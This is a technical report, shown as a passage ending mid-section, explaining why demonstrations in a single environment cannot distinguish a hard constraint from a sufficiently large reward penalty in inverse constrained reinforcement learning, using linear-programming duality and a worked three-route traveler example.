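# Why demonstrations in one environment cannot tell a hard constraint from a reward penalty

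## What is observed, and what could explain it?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner watches an agent act and infers what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. But a good reward is often hard to write down. An engineer may be unable to define careful driving, for example, but still be able to record hours of it.

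A careful driver wants to arrive soon but also stops at red lights, which is easier to describe as following a rule than as pursuing a goal. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) remark that most rewards have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that designers can usually write down the task but not the other things. This suggests a second inverse problem, called constraint inference or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, in which the learner is given the task and infers the rules. In the paper's cartoon example, the shorter way to a goal crosses a bridge where a lion sits, and the expert takes a longer way over another bridge. A learner who knows only that shorter trips earn more reward can conclude that there is some reason to avoid the first bridge.

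A lion is a danger, though, and a danger can be described either as a rule that nobody may enter a place or as a large penalty for entering it. Under either description, the expert takes the other bridge. The question is whether watching the expert in one unchanging setting could ever give evidence for one description over the other.

### Decision processes and constraints

The usual model of such a setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The discounted return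 of that trajectory is r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + ⋯. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an agent called the expert. The learner assumes that the expert acts optimally or nearly so.

The expected return can also be written in terms of how often a policy visits each pair of a state and an action. The expected discounted number of visits to a pair, ρ(s, a), is the probability that the policy reaches the pair at step t, multiplied by γ to the power t and summed over all steps. The values of ρ(s, a) for all pairs make up the policy's occupancy measure. (*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), multiplies it by 1 − γ, which only changes the scale.) The expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same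 occupancy measure earn the same return whatever the reward.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a nonnegative cost c(s, a) and a limit d. The agent maximizes expected return among the policies whose expected discounted cost, the sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a), is at most d. If the cost is 1 in certain states and 0 elsewhere, this sum is the expected discounted number of visits to those states.

A limit of zero has a special meaning. Costs cannot be negative, so any chance at all of visiting a costly pair would push the total above zero, and the agent must never go there. This is a hard constraint. A positive limit gives a budget constraint, under which the agent may enter costly states now and then as long as the average stays within d. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, explain the difference with the rule "do not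 use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint the rule binds every trip. As a budget constraint it binds the average over trips, and a trip that uses five units is acceptable if others use less. (The hard version still fits the zero limit: let the state record the energy used so far, attach a cost to every state in which the total has passed three units, and allow no cost.)

Papers in this literature use "soft constraint" in different senses. Gaurav and colleagues, like most others, use it for a budget constraint, which caps the average cost. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses it for a numerical penalty on each violation, where the agent tries to keep the total penalty small but faces no limit. The two need separate names, so this report calls the second a penalized reward, r(s, a) − λ c(s, a), which subtracts λ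 for each unit of cost.

A hard constraint can be a rule the expert must follow or a physical limit on what the expert can do. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) imagine a generic model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never exceeds 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Scobee and Sastry count both bounds as constraints. Recorded trips would look the same whether the law or the engine set each bound, so even a correctly inferred hard constraint doesn't show whether the expert is forbidden to cross it or unable to.

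### What the learner is given and what it returns

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the states, actions and transition probabilities, together with demonstrations or the expert's whole policy, and returns a reward for which the observed behavior is optimal. Constraint inference takes the same inputs plus a nominal reward and returns constraints. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the two this way. Scobee and Sastry return the constraints as a set of forbidden state-action pairs, while Gaurav and colleagues return a cost function whose limit they fix in advance. Fixing the limit loses no generality, because doubling both the cost and a positive limit leaves the constraint unchanged.

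Gaurav and colleagues take the reward as given because, they write, it is difficult to say whether a demonstrated behavior obeys a constraint, maximizes a reward, or does both. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes less. It starts from several objectives instead of one reward, supposes that the demonstrations come from a few types of expert who weigh those objectives differently, and infers the weights along with the constraints that all the types share. A method that takes less as given has to choose among more combinations of reward and constraint.

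### Four explanations of one choice

A small example shows the difficulty. A traveler can reach a town by three routes. Route A has a reward of 2 and crosses field X. Route B has a reward of 1 and crosses no field. Route C has a reward of 0 and crosses field Y. Each route is a single action that gives its reward immediately and ends the trip, so discounting plays no part and the occupancy measure is the share of trips on each route. The expert always takes route B.

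The table gives four explanations and the value each route would have to the traveler if that explanation were true. The penalty in the second explanation could be any number above 1; the table uses 1.5.

| Explanation | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewards 2, 1, 0; X is forbidden | not allowed | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Rewards 2, 1, 0; entering X costs 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Rewards 0, 1, 0; no constraint | 0 | 1 | 0 |
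| 4. Reward 0 everywhere; X and Y are forbidden | not allowed | 0 | not allowed |

B is the best available route in every row. If X is forbidden, the traveler gives up the reward of 2 on route A and takes the better of the other two routes. If X carries a penalty, the traveler can still take route A, but the penalty exceeds the one extra unit of reward that A offers over B. In explanation 3, the learner had the reward wrong. The traveler never found A attractive and prefers B. In explanation 4, the traveler has no preference among the routes and takes B because it is the only one left.

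A budget constraint on X would produce different behavior. Suppose the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the traveler may cross X on up to a quarter of trips. Taking A instead of B gains one unit of reward per trip, so an optimal traveler would take A on a full quarter of trips. Such a budget therefore can't explain an expert who never takes A.

Each row of the table also represents many possible explanations. If X is forbidden, the reward on route A could be 2 or 2,000 and the traveler would still take B. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of the same effect with a budget constraint. There is one state with two actions, and a rule caps the use of one action at three quarters. Once the expert is at the cap, a higher reward for that action doesn't change the optimal behavior. The constraints can vary too. With rewards of 2,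 1 and 0, a traveler would choose B whether barred from both fields or only from X. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) makes the general point that different sets of constraints may explain the same trajectories.

The oldest form of the problem needs no constraints at all. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal and found that there are a great many, a condition they called degeneracy. Their test consists of linear inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action. In matrix form they read

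(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy and P_a those under action a. Each inequality requires that the expert could not do better by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. Put R = 0 and every line becomes 0 ≥ 0. All policies are optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, and so the zero reward fits any expert whatever. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the general difficulty back to a paper by Russell in 1998 and add that it remains even with perfect information about optimal behavior.

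Zero reward on its own is a weaker explanation than explanation 4 because it allows route B without predicting it. A traveler who cares about nothing and picks at random would take B ten times in a row with a probability of 1 in 59,049. But an indifferent traveler doesn't have to pick at random to be optimal, and Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent may happen to behave exactly like one with real preferences. If X and Y are also forbidden, B is the only route left, so the traveler is certain to take it.

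### When explanations cannot be distinguished

Observations cannot distinguish two explanations if both give every possible result the same probability. For an expert who always acts optimally, each of the four explanations gives route B a probability of 1 and the other routes a probability of 0, so a record of a thousand trips along B also has a probability of 1 under each. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1. A learner who thought a penalty on X was three times as likely as a prohibition before the first trip should still think so after the thousandth.

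More data would not remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise this point by treating a source of data as a function from rewards to what the learner observes. Even unlimited data reveal only the function's value at the true reward, so the learner cannot rule out any other reward with the same value. The argument also applies if the function takes a reward together with a constraint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

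All this holds for observations in a single environment. The phrase means that the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the starting states and the task reward stay the same from one demonstration to the next. The task reward is fixed, which does not mean that the learner knows it; explanations 3 and 4 are guesses that it differs from 2, 1, 0. (Amin and Singh use "environment" more narrowly, for a decision process without its reward.)

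Amin and Singh separate two reasons why a reward may be impossible to identify. The first, which they call representational unidentifiability, covers rewards that differ only in their units. Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 describe the same traveler as rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so no experiment could tell them apart. Amin and Singh also put the zero reward in this category, since it remains a possible answer after any number of experiments. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when rewards really do differ but the difference doesn't show in the one environment observed. In their example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps a square y has a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever some shortest path to x allows it. The observed paths fit both explanations, and telling them apart takes a grid with different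 walls. Telling a prohibition on X from a penalty of 1.5 on X is a problem of this second kind.

If the learner only has to copy the expert in the same environment, the choice of explanation makes no difference, because every explanation in the table leads to route B. It matters once the rewards or the transitions change. If route B is closed, for example, a planner that treats X as forbidden takes route C across Y, while one that assigns X a penalty of 1.5 takes route A across X. A planner that treats both fields as forbidden has no route left.

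## Why does obeying a constraint also maximize some penalized reward?

The traveler takes route B whether field X is forbidden or carries a penalty of more than 1. Similarly, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if an expert earns as much task reward as possible while obeying a constraint, there is a finite multiplier λ for which the expert's policy also maximizes the penalized reward r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) without the constraint. The proof uses linear programming, the theory of maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. For a hard constraint, a short further argument gives the size of the penalty.

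### The constrained problem as a linear program

A policy's expected return and expected discounted cost are both linear functions of its occupancy measure, ρ(s, a). Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) describe it as well known that one can therefore rewrite a constrained decision process as a linear program whose variables are the values of ρ(s, a). Using action probabilities as the variables would not give a linear program, because the probability of an early action multiplies the probabilities of everything that follows.

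Not every list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure, since visits have to add up. Let ν(s′) be the probability of starting in state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s. The program is:

maximize Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = ν(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,

ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

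These are the flow equations, one for each state. The left side is the expected discounted number of visits to s′. The right side adds up the two ways of being in s′, which are starting there and arriving from the state one step earlier. Summing the equations over all states shows that the numbers ρ(s, a) always total 1/(1 − γ).

Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations. Conversely, every nonnegative solution ρ is the occupancy measure of some policy, and *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard way to construct it. In each state that has visits, the policy takes action a with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total for that state. In a state without visits, any probabilities work. With this policy fixed, the flow equations have one unknown per state, the number of visits to it, and they have exactly one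 solution because γ is below 1. Both ρ and the policy's own occupancy measure solve them, so they are equal. Choosing the best ρ in the program is therefore the same as choosing the best policy whose expected cost is at most d.

In the traveler's program, let x_A, x_B and x_C be the shares of trips on the three routes. The traveler maximizes 2x_A + x_B, with shares that are nonnegative and add up to 1. A hard constraint on X adds the condition x_A ≤ 0, and the solution is then x_B = 1.

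### From the constraint to a multiplier

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which looks for the lowest upper bound on what the original program can achieve. To find such a bound here, pick a number V(s) for each state and a number λ ≥ 0 that together satisfy

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state and action, where the sum runs over the next state s′. Any such V(s) is at least as large as the penalized return that an agent can collect from state s onward.

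Now take any policy π, whether or not it obeys the constraint. Multiply each inequality by the policy's ρ(s, a) and add them all up. The flow equations cancel every term in V except those for the starting states, which leaves

J(π) − λ C(π) ≤ Σ ν(s) V(s),

where J(π) is the policy's expected task return and C(π) its expected discounted cost. So the right-hand side is a ceiling on the penalized return of every policy. If π does obey the constraint, C(π) is at most d, and moving the cost term across gives

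J(π) ≤ Σ ν(s) V(s) + λ d.

This is the upper bound on the constrained problem, and the dual program chooses V and λ to make it as small as possible.

The duality theorem of linear programming says that if a linear program has an optimal solution, its dual has one too, and the two optimal values are equal. The constrained problem has an optimal solution as long as at least one policy obeys the constraint, because the variables cannot grow beyond a total of 1/(1 − γ). So there are finite numbers V* and λ* for which every constrained-optimal policy π* satisfies

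J(π*) = Σ ν(s) V*(s) + λ* d.

Subtract λ* C(π*) from both sides:

J(π*) − λ* C(π*) = Σ ν(s) V*(s) + λ* [d − C(π*)].

The bracket cannot be negative, because π* obeys the constraint. The penalized return of π* is therefore at least Σ ν(s) V*(s). No policy can exceed that sum, so π* attains it exactly. This makes π* optimal under the reward r − λ*c, even among policies that violate the constraint.

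The argument doesn't depend on which optimal policy we choose as π*, so the same λ* works for all of them. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the same result for several constraints, each with its own multiplier: every policy that is optimal under the constraints is also optimal for the penalized reward. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that, under appropriate conditions, the original and dual programs have equal values for processes with a total cost criterion.

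The dual of the traveler's problem has two unknowns, the value v of setting out and the multiplier λ. Under a hard constraint on X, the dual minimizes v subject to v ≥ 2 − λ for route A, v ≥ 1 for route B and v ≥ 0 for route C. The smallest possible v is 1, which is what the constrained traveler earns, and any λ ≥ 1 achieves it.

### What the multiplier measures

Because the ceiling equals the penalized return of π*, the term λ* [d − C(π*)] in the proof must be zero. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either the expert uses the whole allowance d or the multiplier is zero.

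λ* can be thought of as a price. If travelers could buy permission to cross field X a little more often, one who hadn't used the whole allowance would pay nothing for more, while one who had might pay up to the task reward that the extra allowance makes available. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, a RAND Corporation paper on allocating scarce resources, note that people often interpret these multipliers as "dual prices". The usual methods for solving a linear program also produce the multipliers.

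The inequalities that define V have a slackness condition too. Wherever the expert's ρ(s, a) is positive, the inequality for that pair must be an equality, or the sum would fall short of the ceiling. So each action the expert takes is a best action from that state onward under the penalized reward. An action the expert never takes may be just as good or worse. The traveler's action satisfies v = 1 exactly, while Route A, at a penalty of 1.5, has a value of only 0.5.

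### Hard constraints

Under a hard constraint, the limit d is zero, so ρ(s, a) must be zero for every pair with a positive cost. Solving the program is equivalent to deleting those pairs and finding the best policy that uses only the remaining ones.

This case needs separate treatment because many statements of the duality result exclude it. For example, *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on a theorem that assumes Slater's condition, which in this setting requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. No policy can meet that requirement when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative. In general optimization problems, a finite multiplier may not exist without Slater's condition, but linear programs do not need the condition. The proof above used only linear programming duality and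 the existence of one obedient policy, so it holds unchanged for d = 0.

Complementary slackness gives no information in the hard case. The allowance is zero and every obedient policy uses exactly zero of it, so λ* [d − C(π*)] vanishes whatever the multiplier is. That leaves room for many multipliers, and in fact every λ above λ* works as well. To see this, write J₀ for the highest task return available to a policy that never incurs a cost. A constrained-optimal policy has return J₀ and cost zero, so its penalized return is J₀ for any multiplier. For an arbitrary policy π and any λ larger than λ*,

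J(π) − λ C(π) = [J(π) − λ* C(π)] − (λ − λ*) C(π) ≤ J₀ − (λ − λ*) C(π).

If π has any chance of a violation, C(π) is positive and its penalized return is strictly below J₀. Such a policy cannot be optimal. If π has no chance of a violation, its penalized return is just its task return, which equals J₀ only if π is optimal under the constraint. So for every λ above λ*, the constrained problem and the penalized problem have exactly the same optimal policies. (With a positive limit the match is looser, and too large a multiplier makes the agent more cautious than the constraint requires.)

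At λ* itself, the constrained-optimal policies are optimal for the penalized reward, but other policies may tie with them. A traveler who faces a penalty of exactly 1 for entering X is indifferent between route A, worth 2 − 1, and route B, worth 1. If that traveler chose between them at random, a long run of trips on B would be evidence against a penalty of exactly 1. A slightly larger penalty, such as 1.0001, removes the tie.

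The exact match between the two sets of optimal policies also makes the demonstrations uninformative. Many environments have several optimal policies, and an expert has to choose among them. When the sets are equal, the expert could break ties in the same way under either explanation, so a learner who expects the same tie-breaking habits under both assigns each demonstration the same probability under both.

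Control theory has a similar result for controllers, its counterpart to policies. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls a value function safe if all of its optimal controllers are safe and optimal for the constrained problem, and proves that any large enough penalty for failure produces such a function. The argument compares states instead of whole policies. Some states are not failures but lead to failure whatever the controller does afterward. The viability kernel is the set of states from which a controller can stay safe forever. If states outside the kernel are less attractive than those inside it, an optimal controller never leaves it. So a traveler who obeys a hard constraint on X must also avoid any path that leads into X with no way to turn back, and a large enough penalty on X alone produces this behavior.

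### The smallest sufficient penalty

How large does the penalty have to be? A penalized reward reproduces a hard constraint only if no violating policy has a penalized return above J₀. For a policy with positive expected cost,

J(π) − λ C(π) ≤ J₀ is equivalent to λ ≥ [J(π) − J₀] / C(π).

The numerator is the gain from violation, the extra task return that the policy earns over the best obedient one. The denominator is its expected discounted number of violations, if each costly step has a cost of 1. The multiplier has to be at least as large as this ratio for every violating policy. So the smallest sufficient penalty is

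λ* = the maximum of [J(π) − J₀] / C(π) over deterministic policies π with C(π) > 0,

or zero if that maximum is negative or there is no violating policy.

To show that no policy does better than J₀, we only need to check deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Once the penalty is part of the reward, the agent faces an ordinary decision process without constraints, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

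This also gives a second proof that λ* is finite, without using duality. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the maximum is over finitely many real numbers. (With infinitely many actions, the ratios may have no maximum.) There are usually too many policies to check one by one. Even ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ policies, slightly more than a million. But the linear program gives a sufficient λ without enumerating them. A cruder bound uses the fact that the gain is at most the difference between the largest and smallest rewards, divided by 1 − γ. Dividing this by the smallest positive C(π) among deterministic policies also gives a sufficient penalty.

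For the traveler, J₀ is 1, the reward on route B. Only route A enters X. It earns 1 more than J₀ and enters X once, so λ* = 1/1 = 1, which matches the solution of the dual program.

Suppose there is also a shortcut along the edge of X. It has a reward of 2, like route A, but it is poorly marked, and the traveler strays into X on one trip in a hundred. A hard constraint forbids even a small chance of entering X, so a traveler under one still takes route B. The shortcut earns 1 more than route B and has 0.01 expected violations, so its ratio is 1/0.01 = 100. The smallest sufficient penalty, λ*, is the larger of the ratios for route A and the shortcut, so it rises from 1 to 100. The table gives the value of each route at several penalties. Route C is always worth 0 and is never the best.

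| Penalty on X | Route A | Shortcut | Route B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A or shortcut |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.985 | 1 | shortcut |
| 50 | −48 | 1.5 | 1 | shortcut |
| 100 | −98 | 1 | 1 | shortcut or B |
| 150 | −148 | 0.5 | 1 | B |

A penalty of 1.5 is enough to keep the traveler off route A but lowers the shortcut's value by only 0.015. If the chance of straying were one in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. The policies that determine λ* often have a modest gain and a very small risk.

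Delay also increases the penalty needed to rule out a violation, because later penalties are discounted. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a choice gains 1 immediately but leads to a single visit to X twenty steps later, the visit counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the penalty has to be above about 8.2. If the policy instead spends several steps in X for the same gain, the penalty applies at each step, so a smaller penalty per step is enough to rule it out.

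A related threshold appears in *ROSARL* (2023), which concerns training agents to be safe through rewards alone. Unsafe states end the task, and the agent should minimize the probability of reaching them, even if no policy can bring it down to zero. *ROSARL* defines a reward value for unsafe states, called the Minmax penalty, and proves that with any reward below it, every optimal policy minimizes that probability. With any reward above it, some optimal policies do not. The threshold depends on the decision process's diameter and controllability. In a test on a chain of states with varying randomness, penalties based on only one of these did not always give the safest behavior. When the randomness parameter was close to 1, a penalty based on the diameter alone was only slightly off but still produced unsafe policies. This is consistent with the table above, where the traveler's best choice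 is the shortcut at a penalty of 99 and route B at a penalty of 101.

Both the gain and the expected number of violations depend on the task reward and the transition probabilities. Stating a prohibition on X doesn't require knowing either of them. A penalty has to be the right size for the environment to imitate the prohibition, so it may stop doing so when the environment changes.

### From a penalty back to a constraint

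The argument also runs in the opposite direction. Suppose that an expert faces no constraint and maximizes r − λc for some λ ≥ 0. Let π be the expert's policy and set the limit d equal to C(π), the cost that the policy happens to incur. Then π is also optimal for the task reward alone among all policies that keep their cost within d. To prove it, take any policy π′ with C(π′) ≤ C(π). Because π is optimal for the penalized reward, J(π′) − λ C(π′) ≤ J(π) − λ C(π), which rearranges to

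J(π′) ≤ J(π) − λ [C(π) − C(π′)] ≤ J(π).

The last step holds because λ and the bracket are both nonnegative. So no policy with the same cost or less earns more task reward than the expert.

Everett proved this in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. He was studying how to divide limited resources among independent activities, but his theorem covers any real-valued objective on any set, subject to limits on finitely many other quantities, and requires neither linearity nor a finite number of choices. His method was to guess the multipliers, solve the unconstrained problem, see how much of each resource the solution uses, and adjust the guess. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution of some constrained problem, although it may not find one for the particular limits of interest.

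If the expert's policy incurs no cost, the limit in Everett's theorem is zero, and a hard constraint explains the behavior. A traveler who faces a penalty of 150 on X takes route B and never enters X, exactly as if X were forbidden. With a penalty of 1.5 and the shortcut available, the traveler takes the shortcut and enters X on one trip in a hundred. The limit is then 0.01 visits per trip, and a hard constraint on X cannot explain the behavior. A hard constraint and a penalty are therefore indistinguishable only when the expert never incurs the cost. In that case, every optimal policy under a hard constraint on certain states is also optimal under a large enough penalty on them, and every optimal policy under a penalty that makes the expert avoid those states completely is also optimal under the hard constraint.

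Everett's direction, from a multiplier to a constraint, takes a few lines of algebra and holds for arbitrary functions. Going from a constraint to a multiplier requires some structure, and Brooks and Geoffrion point out that in many practical problems no suitable multipliers exist. The standard conditions for their existence are that the set of choices is convex (it contains every mixture of its members), the objective is concave and the constraint functions are convex, along with one of several mild technical requirements. A short list of separate options is not a convex set, but Brooks and Geoffrion observe that the conditions are met if the decision maker may randomize among the options, because the problem then becomes a linear program. Decision processes already allow randomization. If an agent flips a coin between two policies at the beginning of each trajectory, its occupancy measure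 is halfway between theirs, and by the recipe above some single policy has that occupancy measure too.

### Why this is more than the fact that some reward fits

A reward that fits any given behavior is easy to find. If an expert always takes the same action in each state, a reward of 1 for those actions and 0 for all others makes the expert's policy optimal. Ng and Russell noted that a reward of zero everywhere also fits, and Kim, Swamy and colleagues add in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) that it is often the only reward function that makes the expert exactly optimal. If the claim were only that some reward explains an expert who obeys a constraint, these examples would prove it, but a learner could reasonably dismiss it, because a reward that only lists what the expert did has no independent plausibility.

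The Lagrangian result uses the same task reward r and cost c as the constrained explanation. It adds only a penalty weight on c, and in the hard case any weight above λ* works. If it is plausible that the traveler wants the rewards 2, 1 and 0 and has some objection to field X, there is no obvious reason to rule out that the objection is a large penalty.

Some behavior can rule out every penalized reward, although an arbitrary reward can always be chosen to fit it. Suppose the traveler always took route C. A reward of 1 on C and 0 elsewhere would fit, but no penalty on X would, because route B is worth 1 and route C is worth 0 at any penalty. A prohibition on X would not fit either. Both explanations are thus consistent with route B and would be refuted by route C. For any multiplier above λ*, they exclude exactly the same policies in this environment.

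Simplicity also gives little reason to prefer either the constraint or the penalized reward. Both need the same description of where the costs are. The penalized reward also needs a multiplier, but the multiplier doesn't have to be precise. "Any penalty over 100" describes the traveler with the shortcut as accurately as "never enter X".

### How learning algorithms use the equivalence

Algorithms that infer constraints depend on this relationship, because the usual way to compute a constrained-optimal policy is to solve a series of penalized problems. Kim and colleagues use an automatic form of Everett's guess-and-adjust procedure, which alternates between two steps. The first finds a policy that maximizes r − λc for the current λ. The second changes λ by a step size times the difference between the policy's cost and the limit, raising λ if the cost is over the limit and lowering it, but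 never below zero, if the cost is under.

For the traveler with the original three routes and a hard constraint on X, the routine with a step size of 0.6 starts at λ = 0 and finds route A, which has a constraint cost of 1. It raises λ to 0.6, but route A is still worth 1.4, so it finds A again and raises λ to 1.2. Route A is now worth only 0.8, so the routine finds route B and leaves λ unchanged. With a step size of 10, it would have stopped at λ = 10 after one increase. The final multiplier is above λ* in both cases, but its value depends on the step size and does not measure how strongly anyone objects to entering X.

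To learn an unknown constraint, Kim and colleagues place this routine inside a larger search. They look for a cost function c, a multiplier λ and a policy π that solve

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, r − λc) is the expected penalized return of π. The minimum over π compares the expert with the best possible competitor under the penalized reward. The maximum over c and λ then looks for a penalty that makes the expert compare as well as possible. Kim and colleagues describe the effect as finding constraints that forbid highly rewarding behavior which the expert could have chosen but did not.

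In the traveler example, let c be 1 in field X and 0 elsewhere. The expert's penalized return on route B is 1 for any λ. The best competitor earns 2 − λ on route A if λ is below 1, and otherwise earns 1 on route B. The objective is therefore λ − 1 when λ is below 1, and 0 when λ is 1 or more. Zero is the maximum because the expert's own policy is always among the competitors. Penalties of 1.5 and 1,000 both reach it, so the objective cannot distinguish between them. It also cannot rule out a cost function that includes field Y as well, which reaches zero too because route C was already worse than B.

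Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee about how an agent behaves when it is trained to obey the constraint their search finds after enough rounds. The agent earns at least as much task reward as the expert, and its violations of the true constraint exceed the expert's by an amount that shrinks toward zero. They do not promise to recover the true constraint. They write that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

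The multiplier λ and the cost c appear in this objective only as the product λc, and *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) concludes that they need not be learned separately. This holds if the set of candidate cost functions contains every nonnegative multiple of each member. Every product λc is then itself a candidate, so searching over cost functions alone can do as well as searching over both. It cannot do better, because the joint search includes λ = 1. Both searches therefore reach the same best value, and dropping the separate search over λ reduces the problem from three levels to two. The paper also shows that if the candidate costs and rewards form the same suitable vector space as well, constraint inference becomes a case of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner looks for a correction to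 a known reward.

Earlier methods often represented the constraint with a classifier that outputs a value between 0 and 1. A cost in that range cannot include a multiplier of 100, as the traveler's shortcut would require, so those methods needed λ as a separate quantity. The simplest version of Hugessen and colleagues' method clips the learned cost to a range from 0 to 20 and rescales the task reward to compensate. They acknowledge that this clipping violates their condition on multiples. Their preferred version sets no upper bound on the cost and discourages positive costs only along the expert's trajectories, where the cost should be zero if the expert never breaks the rules.

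Hugessen and colleagues tested the merged form on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. They compared it with an established method that learns the multiplier separately, and measured the reward collected before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. With several additions to stabilize training, the merged form collected significantly more reward on all four summary statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three of them. However, the two methods also used different algorithms to train the policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging, and results varied widely between runs. Hugessen and colleagues decline to conclude that the simpler, merged form is always better, but the experiments give no sign that the separate multiplier provided any benefit the merged cost could not.

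Yue and colleagues call the merged approach inverse reward correction and describe all the corrections that fit an expert in a given environment. A correction Δr fits if every action the expert takes has the highest available value under the reward r + Δr. The corresponding description for cost functions adds the condition that any action that would earn more task reward than the expert's choice must lead to more cost, because otherwise the expert could have taken it and done better. To check this condition, a learner has to estimate how much each alternative action would earn, which takes data. Yue and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs under the same sampling scheme, and the bound for cost functions grows faster by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The bounds show only how many samples are enough, so the actual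 difference could be smaller. The saving in samples applies to learning in one environment, and Yue and colleagues find that the corrections may no longer keep an agent safe in another.

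## Where does the equivalence become inexact?

In a finite environment, a hard constraint and a large enough penalty have exactly the same optimal policies, so an optimal expert's demonstrations cannot distinguish them. This exact match depends on the constraint's limit being zero, the agent having finitely many actions, and the expert never making a mistake. If any of these conditions fails, the constraint and the penalty can lead to different behavior, although the difference may be too small to observe.

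### Budget constraints and ties

Suppose the traveler may enter field X on at most a quarter of trips. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for routes A, B and C, an optimal traveler takes A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75, for an expected reward of 1.25. If a penalty of λ for each entry replaces the limit, route A is worth 2 − λ and route B is still worth 1. The traveler then always takes A if λ is below 1 and always takes B if λ is above 1. The mixture is optimal only at λ = 1, because the two routes are then equally good. But so is any other division of trips between A and B, including always taking A, which uses four times the allowance.

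So the penalized reward allows the observed mixture but doesn't predict it. An appendix to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains an example with the same kind of tie. Two actions are worth 0 and 1, and the second is capped at three quarters. The only multiplier that works is 1, and it makes every policy optimal.

A graph shows why the zero limit is different. Let F(d) be the highest task return available when the limit is d. For the traveler, F(d) = 1 + d, because each extra trip on A instead of B adds 1. A policy that costs d and earns F(d) is optimal under the penalty λ if every policy π satisfies

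J(π) ≤ F(d) + λ [C(π) − d].

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ that meets the graph of F at d. A multiplier works if this line never falls below the graph. At d = 0, the graph has no points to the left, because no policy has a negative cost, so any slope of 1 or more works. At d = 0.25, the graph continues in both directions, so only a line that runs along it works. That line also touches the two ends of the graph, which represent always taking B and always taking A, so those two policies tie with the mixture.

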